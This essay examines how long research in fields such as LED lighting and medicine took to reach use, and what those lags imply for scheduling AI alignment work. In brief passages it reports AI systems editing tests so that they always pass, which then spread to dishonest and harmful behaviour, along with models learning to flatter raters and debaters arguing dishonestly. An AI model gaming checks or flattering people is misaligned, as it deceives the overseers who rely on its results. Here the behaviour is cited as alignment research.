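# How long research takes to pay off in other sciences, and what that implies for AI alignment

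## What a research lag is and why it matters for AI alignment

A research lag is the time between a research event, such as the first publication of a result, and some use of that result. These lags matter for AI alignment because many people in the field expect very capable AI systems fairly soon, and a safety method that comes after those systems does little to make them safe. Anyone choosing between alignment projects therefore has to guess whether each one will pay off in time. Alignment is too young to have many finished cases to base those guesses on, but older sciences have plenty, and historians, economists and medical researchers have measured how long discoveries in those sciences took to reach practice.

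In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir_Nesov (2025) sorted alignment work by how soon it might become useful. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and AI control (keeping a model from doing harm even if its goals are bad) could plausibly find uses soon. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what goal-seeking systems are and how they decide, might need decades of human effort. He thought the slow work was still worth doing, because capable AI systems could later finish what people had begun. A commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, replied that short timelines probably make such work about ten times less useful, because it takes time away from work on existing systems. The factor of ten is a guess, and neither writer cited a measured lag. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* favours ready-to-use techniques if AI arrives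 soon, but warns that some work for longer timelines loses value if nobody starts it now.

Regulators face a similar unknown when they consider slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that slower gains in capability could give alignment and related safety work an extra year or two. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) points out that extra time is worth having only if research turns it into protection, and that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. In Gan's numerical scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the regulator allows, so research has to halve the danger 5.8 times. If a laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety, that takes at least 17 of the 30 months available. If the research is half as productive, it takes 34 months and misses the deadline. Gan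 fitted the scenario to other forecasters' judgements, so the months are illustrative. The model also assumes, optimistically, that new knowledge lowers the danger as soon as somebody has it. Any delay between finding a method and installing it would have to fit into the remaining time, which is at most 13 months.

### What alignment research consists of

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that their developers and users intend. One long-running line of theoretical work is on debate, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for a person to check. Two AI systems argue over an answer, each looking for flaws in the other's case, until they have narrowed the dispute to a point simple enough for a human to judge.

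*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its version of debate with an example. An AI system, Alice, defends a claim by listing two thirds of the published papers on the subject as sound and supporting it. All parties agree that a majority of papers would settle the matter. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers are sound and support it, so Alice has wrongly listed at least one sixth of the whole literature (2/3 − 1/2). A second system, Bob, picks a paper at random from her list and has at least a one in four chance, (1/6)/(2/3), of finding a wrong entry. Ten independent draws raise his chance of finding one to about 94 per cent, and the human only has to judge a handful of papers.

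If Alice had claimed only 50 of the 99 papers, one bad entry would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that her case is that fragile. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy under these rules. The proof covers idealised debaters, and somebody still has to turn it into a way of training real ones.

Other alignment research consists of experiments on trained models. AI systems learning to write software often cheat when the training environment has a slight fault, for example by editing the tests so that they always pass. Li and colleagues cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which systems that had learned to cheat on code went on to behave dishonestly and harmfully in settings unrelated to code. A developer could act on that finding in the next training run by repairing the tests. The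 debate theorem would take much longer to turn into a working product, and a person choosing between projects has to estimate how large such differences are.

### The stages of a lag

A lag is a subtraction, the date of a use minus the date of a research event, and it means nothing until someone has named both. Between a discovery and its general use there are usually two dates worth marking, which split the whole into three stages:

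- **Discovery to proof of concept.** The stage ends when someone shows that the result can do the job at all, however badly or expensively.
- **Proof of concept to first use.** The stage ends when someone outside research relies on the result. The first use that changes practice is the payoff.
- **First use to wide use.** The stage ends when most of those who could use the result do so.

A related term, the adoption lag, is the time from a working solution to its wide use. Whether alignment requires wide use or only first use depends on which companies could build dangerous systems. If the main worry is one company that is far ahead, first use at that company may be enough. If several companies could each build a dangerous system, a method used by only one of them leaves most of the problem unsolved.

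The history of the light-emitting diode, or LED, shows how much the length of a research lag depends on the chosen start and end points. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Efficient blue light-emitting diodes leading to bright and energy-saving white light sources* (2014), the scientific background to that year's Nobel Prize in Physics, begins in 1907, when H. J. Round of the Marconi company reported that a crystal of carborundum glowed under a voltage. According to the Nobel Prize website's *Popular information*, neither Round nor Oleg Losev, who studied the effect more closely in the 1920s and 1930s, knew enough physics to explain it. Sources disagree on the date of the first visible LED. *Popular information* puts the red LED at the end of the 1950s, while the US Department of Energy's *Top 8 Things You Didn't Know About LEDs* credits Nick Holonyak with the first visible LED in 1962.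 By the late 1960s several manufacturers were making red and green LEDs, which were used in products such as digital watches and calculators.

Engineers needed a blue LED to make white LEDs that could light a room. The Japanese company Nichia put the first bright blue LED on sale in 1993, according to the Society of Semiconductor Industry Specialists' *World First Commercial Blue LED (Nichia)*, and in 1996 it made a white LED by coating a blue one with a yellow phosphor. The white LED was first used to backlight liquid-crystal screens. It was too inefficient to make a good lamp, producing 5 lumens per watt compared with 20 for an incandescent bulb, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *First delivery of 100 lm/W white LED samples (Nichia)* (2019). White LEDs reached 100 lumens per watt in 2007, but most LED bulbs on sale in 2008 were still not good enough to replace an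 ordinary 60-watt bulb, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2016). The share of American households lit mostly by LEDs rose from 4 per cent in 2015 to 63 per cent in 2024, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *More U.S. homes used LEDs over other bulb types for indoor lighting* (2026).

Three possible starting dates and three possible finishing dates give these lags:

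| Starting event | Red and green LEDs in production (late 1960s) | White LEDs behind screens (1996) | LEDs the main light in most US homes (by 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round's glowing crystal (1907) | about 60 years | 89 years | up to 117 years |
| First visible LED (1962, on the Department of Energy's date) | under 10 years | 34 years | up to 62 years |
| First device-quality crystals of gallium nitride, the blue LED's material (1986) | no lag: production came earlier | 10 years | up to 38 years |

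Every figure in the table is a correct measure of how long the LED took, for some choice of start and end points. The short figures result from starting at a late breakthrough or ending at the first modest product. Someone could therefore use the LED to argue that research pays off quickly, or that it pays off slowly, without misstating a date.

The LED also shows that a research lag includes every calendar year, even those when few people were working on the problem. Philips considered gallium nitride for lighting at the end of the 1950s and filed a patent, but its researchers could grow the material only as a powder and turned to something else. Laboratories in the United States, Japan and Europe took it up again around 1970 but stopped for lack of progress, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. Isamu Akasaki, who later shared the Nobel Prize, began working on it in 1974.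 Blue LEDs therefore took so long partly because the problem was hard and partly because most laboratories had given up on it for years. The time between two dates can't show how much of the delay came from each cause.

Debate already has the same ambiguity, though it is much newer. Li and colleagues list experiments with debate between language models from 2023 onwards, five years after the proposal, which gave some evidence that debate helps a weaker judge. By 2025 developers were training models for mathematical reasoning with a scheme that resembles debate, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. The lag is seven years if that counts as first use, but it hasn't ended if first use requires debate in the form its theorists intend, since they are still changing the theory. In 2020 Barnes pointed out that a dishonest debater could produce arguments too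 tangled for an equally able opponent to refute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offered a way round this for one class of problems in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), and Li and colleagues improved on it the next year. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that any theory of debate should be built around learning.

### The outside view

Most people predict when a project will succeed by listing the remaining steps, estimating how long each will take and adding up the times. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called this the internal approach and argued that it reliably produces estimates that are too short. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but if ten independent problems each have a 10 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of avoiding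 them all is only 35 per cent. Kahneman and Tversky called this error the planning fallacy and observed that scientists are notoriously prone to it.

Their remedy was to ask a different question: "how long do such projects usually last?" The forecaster ignores the details at first and looks at a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to forecast it. Later writers call this the outside view, and the method reference-class forecasting. Knowledge of the particular case comes in afterwards, with a weight that depends on how well such knowledge has predicted outcomes before:

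estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive guess − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, which is 0 if the forecaster's impressions are useless and 1 if they are perfect. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books sell 4,000 on average. If ρ is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800.

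A similar rule governs how wide a range the forecaster should give. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case is the range for its class multiplied by √(1 − ρ²). A correlation (ρ) of 0.4 narrows the range by only 8 per cent. People usually give ranges that are far too narrow. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, the truth typically fell outside intervals meant to be 98 per cent certain more than a quarter of the time. They admitted that nobody had yet tested their full procedure systematically. Applied to research lags, the procedure implies that a scientist with little record of predicting when results reach use should start close to the class average and keep nearly all of the class's spread.

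A prior is the probability a person assigns before considering evidence specific to the case. Kahneman and Tversky explicitly distinguished it from a frequency in a reference class. Such a frequency is information about the class, whereas a prior is whatever the person believed before the latest information came in, wherever that belief came from. Using a historical frequency as a prior is a decision that needs a reason.

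### The argument from historical lags

For alignment, the reasoning would run as follows.

1. Lags in past research have a known distribution.
2. Alignment research is similar enough to that past research to belong in the same reference class.
3. Therefore the distribution of past lags should be the starting estimate for alignment, which evidence about particular projects can then revise.

The word "distribution" matters in this argument, because an average lag gives no probability of meeting a deadline. Imagine two fields whose lags both average 20 years. In one, every result takes between 18 and 22 years. In the other, a quarter of the results take 5 years and the rest take 25. A project that must pay off within six years has no chance on the first pattern and one chance in four on the second. In general, if F(T) is the share of past results that reached use within T years, then F(T) is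 the starting probability that a new result will do so before a deadline T years away. (The deadline is itself a forecast, and a contested one.)

Someone who accepts both premises but has only rough data could reasonably start from a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. The philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished between rules that require a person to set a probability equal to a base rate and rules that merely permit it. In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, Levi (2010) criticized a survey of the subject for overlooking this difference, and added that a probability judgement may be indeterminate, with no single right figure.

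The argument can fail at either of the first two steps of Kahneman and Tversky's procedure, choosing a reference class and assessing its distribution. The second step depends on measurement, and the LED table suggests how widely two honest measurements of the same history can differ. F(T) is also a share of all results, including those that nobody ever used, so a researcher can't calculate it by collecting only famous successes and dating them backwards.

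The other is similarity. Even if we knew past lags perfectly, we could learn little from them about alignment if what made them long or short is absent there. A new drug has to go through trials on patients, for example, while a new training method may need little more than one company's decision to adopt it. The forecast also depends on which past research we compare alignment with, since medicine, mathematics and safety engineering would not all give the same answer. Kahneman and Tversky had doubts about cases close to this one. They gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as a question with little or no relevant data about similar cases, and the time a novel product takes to reach the market as one where a reference class is hard to find. They thought a forecaster could sometimes get round the difficulty by comparing a different quantity. For example, development projects with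 nothing else in common can still be compared by the percentage they went over budget.

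## The linear model of innovation and its critics

The lag between a discovery and its use is easiest to interpret if the use followed from the discovery. Economists call this picture of technical progress the linear model of innovation, and it usually has four steps. Basic research extends general knowledge of nature. Applied research uses that knowledge to answer a specific practical question. Development turns the answer into something a factory can make, and production makes it in quantity. Some versions add a fifth step, in which the product spreads through the economy.

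In the linear model, each step starts from the result of the previous one, and later steps do not influence earlier ones. If innovation worked this way, the total lag would be the sum of the steps' durations. Anyone who knew how long each step usually lasts could then predict the date of a product from the date of a discovery.

### Where the sequence came from

People often trace the model to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the American government's scientific research in the Second World War. In *Science the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) asked the government to keep funding research in peacetime, above all basic research in universities. He wrote that scientists do such research "without thought of practical ends" and called it "the pacemaker of technological progress". He thought nobody could predict what a single investigation would yield, but that some fraction of investigations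 were statistically certain to prove highly useful. He also believed that governments could shorten the later steps, and gave the example of penicillin, which went from the early laboratory stage to large-scale production in a fraction of the time it would have needed without government support. The time lag for penicillin therefore depended on wartime government support as well as on the science.

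The sequence of steps is older than Bush's report. *The Linear Model of Innovation (II)* (Godin, 2009) traces the first version to Maurice Holland of the US National Research Council, who was trying to persuade companies to open research laboratories. In 1928 Holland described a "research cycle" of seven steps: pure research, applied research, invention, industrial research, industrial application, standardization and mass production. He called the interval from discovery to mass production the "time lag" and judged industrial research by how much it shortened it. He claimed that the textile industry had changed little for centuries, then cut its lag to under fifty years once it took up research. He also thought that studying such lags was the surest way to forecast an industry's future.

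The idea of forecasting from research lags is almost a century old and began as part of a sales campaign. Holland's main evidence was short histories of five industries that had all succeeded, including radio and the telephone. Bush was also making a case. In *Completing the Bush Model*, the political scientist Stokes argues that scientists after the war wanted government money without government control, and that Bush's account of basic research gave them a reason to ask for both. Neither Holland nor Bush was testing the model, though that doesn't make it false.

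Godin (2006) argues in *The Linear model of innovation* that statistics are a main reason the model has survived its critics. Governments count research spending under headings such as basic research, applied research and development, so anyone who measures lags with those figures is using data already divided into the model's stages.

Analysts who report a single lag from basic research to application have accepted most of the linear model. They assume that one piece of research started the process, that the application depended on the research rather than the reverse, and that what is eventually used is still recognisably what was discovered. Where those assumptions fail, the interval between the two dates does not measure how long a result took to become useful.

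### Research that starts in the middle

The engineer Stephen Kline and the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg thought the assumptions usually fail. In *An Overview of Innovation*, they argued that the central activity in innovation is design. A company starts with a design for something it thinks people will buy, then tests it, redesigns it, produces it and sells it. At every stage, the designers learn from failed tests and from customers, and go back to change what they made.

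Science runs alongside this chain, which is why Kline and Rosenberg called their account the chain-linked model. Suppose engineers want a car engine that burns a very thin mixture of fuel. They first ask whether they know of a device that would do the job, then ask colleagues, search the literature and consult experts. They should begin new research only if all of that fails, because research is slower and more expensive. Sometimes designers can manage without the science. Manufacturers improved the bicycle for a century, yet when Kline and Rosenberg were writing, nobody had an acceptable analysis of why a bicycle with a rider stays upright.

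The two accounts describe Thomas Edison's role differently. Holland's history of electricity places him fifth, after Volta, Sturgeon, Faraday and Siemens, as the man who applied what others had found. Kline and Rosenberg point out that his lighting system required an analysis of parallel circuits, which he had to pay a mathematician to work out, so this research began after the application it served.

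The finishing date is no clearer than the starting date. Power stations needed 7 pounds of coal to generate a kilowatt-hour in 1910 and less than 0.9 pounds in the 1960s, because of a long series of small improvements that few people outside the industry could name. Kline and Rosenberg also cite a study of oil refining by John Enos, who found that later improvements to four new processes cut costs more than introducing the processes had. In cases like these, a lag measured only up to first use leaves out most of the benefit.

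Some of the delay before research pays off has nothing to do with the research itself. Chemists had largely finished the basic science of synthetic rubber before the First World War, but natural rubber was cheap between the wars and few buyers wanted a substitute. Synthetic rubber became worth making when the Second World War cut off much of the natural supply. The lag was about 25 years, and more chemistry would not have removed the main obstacle, price.

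The spread of an invention can involve further invention. Godin (2013), in *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, describes a debate among anthropologists over whether societies invent things for themselves or copy them from their neighbours. Bronislaw Malinowski argued that societies always adapt the inventions they borrow. If he was right, some of the adoption lag is also research time.

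Kline and Rosenberg rely mainly on examples and leave out military innovation. They cite one count of more than a thousand successful innovations, in which almost three quarters reportedly began with a perceived market need and a quarter with a technical opportunity. That count shows what prompted each project, but not how old the science behind the product was or whether the product could have existed without it. They also accept that new science occasionally starts an innovation directly, and that these rare cases, such as the laser and the semiconductor, can create whole industries.

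### Technology that comes before the science

The steam engine came before the theory that explains it. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published his theory of how much work an ideal engine could get from heat in 1824. Carnot was trying to understand machines that already worked, and his theory became a foundation of thermodynamics. The lag from his theory to the first use of a steam engine is minus 112 years. Engineers later used thermodynamics to design better engines, and the lag for those uses is positive, so no single figure can describe influence that ran in both directions.

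Stokes gives the later case of Irving Langmuir, who worked at General Electric and studied the surfaces of electronic components the company made. Scientists had never seen such surfaces before the components existed, so no amount of funding would have let him start earlier. His work won a Nobel Prize and led to patents that protected General Electric's position for years.

Bush had treated understanding and use as aims that pull research in opposite directions. Stokes treated them as separate questions, which gives four combinations:

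| | No practical use in mind | Practical use in mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks basic understanding** | Niels Bohr working out the structure of the atom | Louis Pasteur founding microbiology |
| **Does not seek it** | Not empty, but Stokes left it unnamed | Edison developing electric light |

The important case for Stokes is Pasteur, who wanted to understand microbes at the deepest level and pursued that by studying spoiled wine, anthrax in sheep and rabies in people. Research of this kind is probably put to use sooner than Bohr's, since somebody with a vineyard or a sick flock already wants the answer. This is a guess, because Stokes offers no measurements of lags.

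### How much of the linear model survives

In 1991 Rosenberg wrote that "everyone knows that the linear model of innovation is dead" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 3873*, 2022). *In Defence of the Linear Model* (Balconi, Brusoni and Orsenigo, 2008) asks why people kept attacking an idea that they all agreed was discredited. It finds that critics rarely defined the model precisely, and concludes that the model was to a considerable extent a straw man. The published version of the essay (Balconi et al., 2010) accepts some of the criticisms and argues that a refined linear model can absorb many of the others. It adds that the model is neutral about policy, since someone who thinks that basic research comes first still needs further assumptions to conclude that a government should pay for it.

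This defence is fairly persuasive about lags. Although users give designers feedback, nobody could have built a laser without some earlier physics, and the time between the two is a real quantity. Records of which patents build on which scientific papers also partly support the linear model. But each lag is between one result and one use. A product that draws on a hundred earlier results has a hundred lags, and an analyst who reports only one has to explain why they chose it.

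### Sorting alignment research by model

Agent foundations is the part of alignment research closest to the linear model. Its researchers hope to understand goal-seeking systems first, and expect that someone will later turn the theory into methods and the methods into working products. Unlike Bush's basic scientists, they have a use in mind from the start, so they belong with Pasteur in Stokes's table. Project Hindsight, a study of the research behind American weapons, called basic research directed if people did it to solve an assigned problem and undirected if they did it to extend knowledge. Agent foundations is closer to directed research. The linear model fits because of the order of the steps. A theorem has a publication date, and a forecaster can reasonably ask how long similar theorems took to reach use. The work can also begin now, before the systems it concerns exist.

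Training from human feedback is a practical tool, but using it also raises research questions. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers of the kind that people rate highly. Raters sometimes prefer flattery to the truth, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to flatter. Researchers then study why that happens and change the training, much as Pasteur learned about microbes from spoiled wine. It would be hard to say which experiment or complaint marked the start of the research behind the next version of the method.

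Interpretability on deployed models has more in common with Langmuir's work, because the structures researchers look for inside a large network don't exist until somebody has trained it. Debate is harder to place, because it began as theory and theorists are still revising it while others test it on language models.

Research that depends on a technology can't start until the technology exists. If the deadline is D years away and the systems a project needs will first exist in S years, researchers have only D − S years, however early someone funds them. The starting probability of success is therefore F(D − S), not F(D), where F(t) is the share of past results that reached use within t years. For example, if the systems arrive in three years and the deadline is in five, the probability is the share that reached use within two years. That share should come from past research that also had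 to wait for its technology, with the lag counted from the technology's arrival. Researchers can start sooner if what they learn from today's weaker models also holds for later ones, which is an empirical question and may have a different answer for each method.

The time research takes to pay off also depends on how quickly people can build something, test it and try again. Kline and Rosenberg call this turnaround time a critical factor when science can't yet predict which designs will work. If each attempt at a safety method had a one in four chance of producing a usable version, a team that needed six months per attempt would make two attempts in a year, and its chance of success would be 1 − 0.75², or about 44 per cent. A team that needed three months would make four attempts, and its chance would be 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 per cent.

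Assuming a constant chance is probably too generous. Kline and Rosenberg compare radical innovation to climbing a mountain on which each apparent summit hides a higher one. A team discovers problem B only after solving problem A, so it can't know in advance how many problems are left. They thought innovators tend to underestimate the number because they are optimists almost by definition.

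## How long biomedical discoveries take to reach patients

Medicine follows the linear model more closely than most fields, because a company must take a new drug through a fixed series of tests before selling it. The best-known estimate is that research evidence takes an average of 17 years to reach clinical practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers that had measured lags in health research. It found that several researchers had arrived at 17 years, but by measuring different parts of the process.

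In 2000, Balas and Boren tried to estimate the whole time from original research to use in practice by adding up durations from separate studies of separate stages. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and when Morris and colleagues allowed for that range, the total became 17 to 23 years. In a 2009 book, Wratschko gave 10 years as the shortest time between a drug's discovery and its sale, and 17 as the longest. A 2008 study of British heart disease research, which Wooding and Grant helped to write, also used 17 years. It took a lag of about 13 years between a paper and the clinical guideline that cited it, and added the time between the grant and the paper.

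In *From Bedside to Bench*, Grant, Green and Mason (2003) measured the time between older and newer research papers, not the time until a treatment reached patients. They took papers published between 1995 and 1999 on a treatment for newborn babies, collected everything those papers cited, and kept the most cited 5 per cent. They repeated this until they had four generations of papers. For mechanical ventilators, the median publication date was 1997 in the newest generation and 1980 in the oldest, a gap of 17 years. The gap was also 17 years for ultrasound and for steroids given before birth, 13 for artificial surfactant (a substance that keeps a premature baby's lungs open), and 21 for intravenous feeding. These figures depend on stopping at four generations. Stopping at three would have given 12 years for ventilators, and a fifth generation would have made every lag longer.

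| Estimate | Starts at | Ends at | Where the 17 comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balas and Boren | Original research | Use in practice | A sum of separate studies, corrected to 17–23 years |
| Grant and colleagues | Oldest of four generations of papers | Newest generation | Three of the five treatments; the others gave 13 and 21 |
| Wratschko | Discovery of a drug | Sale of the drug | The top of a range that starts at 10 |
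| British heart research | Funding of the research | Clinical guideline | About 13 years from paper to guideline, plus an allowance for earlier work |

Morris and colleagues wondered whether the agreement was a coincidence. One explanation they offered is that citation indexes, other records and people's memories don't reach back far enough to capture very long lags, which would hold all the averages down to a similar level.

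Other lags in their review differ widely from 17 years. Papers cited in one set of British guidelines were typically about 8 years old, but their ages ranged from 0 to 49 years. In a set of histories of individual drugs, 11 to 67 years passed between the science that made the drug possible and its sale. One history of the electrocardiogram, the electrical recording of the heartbeat, covers 306 years because it begins with early work on electricity. Only one of the 23 papers, Balas and Boren's, followed research all the way into practice. The usual claim about 17 years is therefore based on a single sum, and the other three estimates don't confirm it.

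### Testing, licensing and delay

Writers on medical research usually divide the process into two parts. The first turns a laboratory finding into something that doctors can test on people. The second makes a treatment that has done well in trials part of ordinary care. Sung (2003) described a block at each point and listed the obstacles, including regulation, high costs, a lack of willing participants and a shortage of qualified investigators. Woolf (2008) stressed that the second part needs different skills from the first, such as knowledge of how people behave, how organisations work and who pays for care.

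Clinical trials test a drug in people in three phases. Phase I gives it to a small number of people, mainly to see whether it is safe. Phase II looks for signs that it works and for the right dose, and phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. The company then applies to a regulator for permission to sell it. DiMasi and colleagues reported in 2003 that American drugs took an average of 7.5 years to get from the first human test to approval. Companies submitted their applications after an average of 6 years, so the regulator's review took about a year and a half. Going by DiMasi's 1991 figures, the review took nearly two years.

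In another study in the review, Sternitzke found a gap of 11.5 years between a drug's synthesis and its approval. This figure and DiMasi's 7.5 years come from different sets of drugs, so Morris and colleagues would caution against subtracting one from the other to estimate the time spent on laboratory and animal work, which would come to about four years.

Adding up the lengths of the stages also overstates the total time when stages overlap. For example, British researchers began a community study of screening for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, in 1984 and reported it in 1991. The first randomized trial started in 1989, so adding the community study's full seven years to the length of the trial would count two years twice.

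Most of the time spent on trials protects patients. Doctors widely gave lidocaine to heart-attack patients as a precaution for 25 years, with no evidence that it worked. Its adoption lag was short, and a longer one would have served patients better. HIV drugs are a harder case, because people were dying and had few alternatives. American regulators let companies apply for approval of almost all of these drugs before completing large trials, and testing went unusually quickly. The risk was probably worth taking, but it was real. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) reports that 25 randomized trials had found treatments that appeared to lengthen the lives of people with HIV before the first powerful drug combinations arrived, and that several of those benefits no longer look credible.

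Some delays do not protect patients. Among AIDS trials run between 1986 and 1996, the median time from registration to completion was 2.6 years. Investigators then typically took another 1.4 years to submit a paper, and journals took 0.8 years to publish it. One review found that trials with favourable results took four to five years to be published, while the rest took six to eight, so doctors learn about effective treatments sooner than about ineffective ones. After publication, a shortage of staff may cause further delay. Britain's National Health Service was slow to offer cognitive behavioural therapy, a form of talking treatment, partly because it had too few trained therapists.

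Treating a guideline's publication as the end of this last stage can make the lag look too long or too short. Some doctors adopt a treatment before any guideline mentions it, and others ignore the guideline for years after it appears.

### Following promising results forward

All the lags so far are for research that was eventually used. In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) instead started with promising research and followed it forward. They searched six leading journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, for articles published between 1979 and 1983 that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They found 101 and checked what had become of each by October 2002.

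| Furthest point reached by October 2002 | Number reaching at least this point | Share of all 101 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomized trial | 27 | 27% |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% |
| Licensed for use in patients | 5 | 5% |
| In extensive use | 1 | 1% |

This is a forward cohort, a set of results chosen at the start and followed to see which are ever used. It is much closer to what a forecaster needs than the 17-year figure. The share that had paid off after roughly two decades, or F(20), was about 5 per cent if payoff means a licence and about 1 per cent if it means extensive use. These percentages are rough because the numbers are small. With 5 successes out of 101, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 11 per cent.

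The sample was also favourable, because it included only findings that had been published in a leading journal and whose authors already saw a medical use for them. The success rate for ordinary laboratory papers is presumably lower, although it would be unfair to count a paper that never aimed at a treatment as a failure.

Most of the losses came early. Of the 101 ideas, 74 never reached a published randomized trial, while 19 of the 27 that did had at least one good result. Evidence from stroke research casts some doubt on whether the 74 were the weaker ideas. Researchers had tested 1,026 treatments for acute stroke in animals, and those that went on to human trials had shrunk the damaged area of the animals' brains by about as much as those that didn't. If researchers choose what to test that haphazardly, some results may have gone unused because nobody tried them.

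If an idea went 10 to 12 years without a published human study, one was unlikely to appear later. A forecaster should therefore give a result still unused after 12 years a much lower chance of being used than it had at the start.

The strongest predictor of human testing was a company's involvement. When one of a paper's authors worked in industry, the idea moved towards human trials about eight times as fast, although the confidence interval runs from 3 to 19. (Ioannidis's 2006 essay says tenfold.) Companies may have sped up the work by paying for it and pushing it along. They may also have joined projects that already looked most likely to succeed, and the comparison can't separate these explanations. In *Materializing research promises*, Ioannidis took the pattern to mean that companies mostly develop research they have been part of from the start and seldom adopt outside ideas.

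In the same commentary, he questioned the usual explanation for these low numbers, that medicine is bad at using good science. He suggested that much of the basic science may not have been ready to use. Laboratories in the 1980s often studied one biological pathway at a time, but most common diseases turned out to involve dozens or hundreds of genes. Faster trials would not have helped a treatment based on a mistaken account of the disease.

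### Working back from famous treatments

In 2008 Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ioannidis and two colleagues published a study that worked backward from prominent treatments. They counted a treatment as prominent if a paper from 1990 to 2004 claimed that it worked and had at least 1,000 citations, which gave them 32 treatments. For each, they measured the time between the earliest publication or patent describing how to make or isolate the substance and the highly cited paper. The median was 24 years, and the middle half of the lags ranged from 14 to 44 years.

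Some of those 32 treatments turned out not to work, or to work less well than the famous paper had claimed. Their median lag was 44 years, compared with 17 for the rest. For example, chemists had known about vitamin E for decades before studies in the 1990s reported implausibly large benefits for preventing heart disease. The 24-year median therefore partly reflects the time between the discovery of old substances and false claims about them. The study concludes that people should be suspicious when somebody announces a large new benefit from an old drug.

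*The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a commentary on research ethics, pointed out that the sample's threshold of 1,000 citations also favours treatments for common or much-discussed diseases. It excluded bone-marrow transplants and all the important antibody drugs for cancer. The finishing date is the date a paper was published, which may be before or after most patients get the treatment.

The 24-year median describes only treatments that became famous, so it is compatible with the forward cohort, in which about 5 per cent of promising ideas had even obtained a licence after a similar time. Somebody who used the median alone would wrongly conclude that nearly half of medical discoveries pay off within 24 years.

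### How much of the research had a medical aim

A separate dispute is about what kind of research led to the successful treatments. The physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps addressed this question in 1976, partly in response to Project Hindsight, which had found that university research contributed little to American weapons. They thought it was wrong to apply that finding to medicine. They asked specialists to vote for the ten most important advances in heart and lung medicine over the previous 30 years, then listed the knowledge each had required. With the help of consultants, they examined about 4,000 articles and chose 529 as essential.

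Of those 529 key articles, 217, or 41 per cent, had no clinical aim. An article counted as clinically oriented if its author mentioned an interest in a disease even briefly, apart from speculation at the end. The share without a clinical aim ranged from about 16 per cent for the prevention of polio to 56 per cent for new methods of diagnosis. Comroe and Dripps classed 62 per cent of the work as basic, meaning it tried to find the mechanism behind an effect. Much of this basic research had a medical aim, so it belongs with Pasteur's in Stokes's table.

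Richard Smith, then an assistant editor of the *British Medical Journal*, called Comroe and Dripps's study unscientific in *Comroe and Dripps revisited* (1987). He objected that nobody could tell how the pair had picked their specialists, how many had replied or how the votes had been counted. *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (2010), by Speaking of Research, a group that campaigns for animal research, replied that the gaps were minor and that a careful researcher could fill them. The group has an interest in the answer, but missing details about a survey don't show that its results were wrong.

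Grant and colleagues found a more serious problem when they tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's study for newborn care, which was that they couldn't settle what counted as essential knowledge. Doctors had known for some time that giving steroids to women about to deliver early could help their babies, but most adopted the treatment only after researchers had combined the results of earlier trials. If the statistical method for combining trials counts as essential to the treatment, the history of almost any treatment extends into statistics, engineering and everything else it relied on. Leaving the method out requires a rule, which Comroe and Dripps had not supplied.

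Grant and colleagues classed only 2 to 21 per cent of the papers in their generations of citations as basic. They classified each paper by its journal, so this result doesn't refute the earlier 62 per cent. *Nature* counted as basic and *Immunology* as clinical investigation, although *Immunology* publishes plenty of laboratory work. More than a third of the papers were in journals with no classification. Grant later told Speaking of Research that he had come to think the measure "too crude".

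Comroe and Dripps started from successful treatments and had no count of the papers that led nowhere, so their figure, even if accurate, would not give the odds that research without a medical aim will help patients. Suppose that 41 per cent of the key papers had no such aim. If such papers made up 80 per cent of everything published, each was much less likely than a clinical paper to become essential, but if they made up 20 per cent, each was more likely.

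### A slow treatment and two fast ones

Steroids for premature birth show how long a treatment can take to be adopted even when almost all the inventing is done. In the late 1960s, the New Zealand obstetrician Mont Liggins noticed that lambs born early after a dose of steroids breathed better than expected. He and the paediatrician Ross Howie published a randomized trial in women in 1972, which found that the treatment helped babies survive. The drug was already on sale, but Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians issued its guidance in 1995, 23 years after the trial, according to the history that Grant and colleagues drafted.

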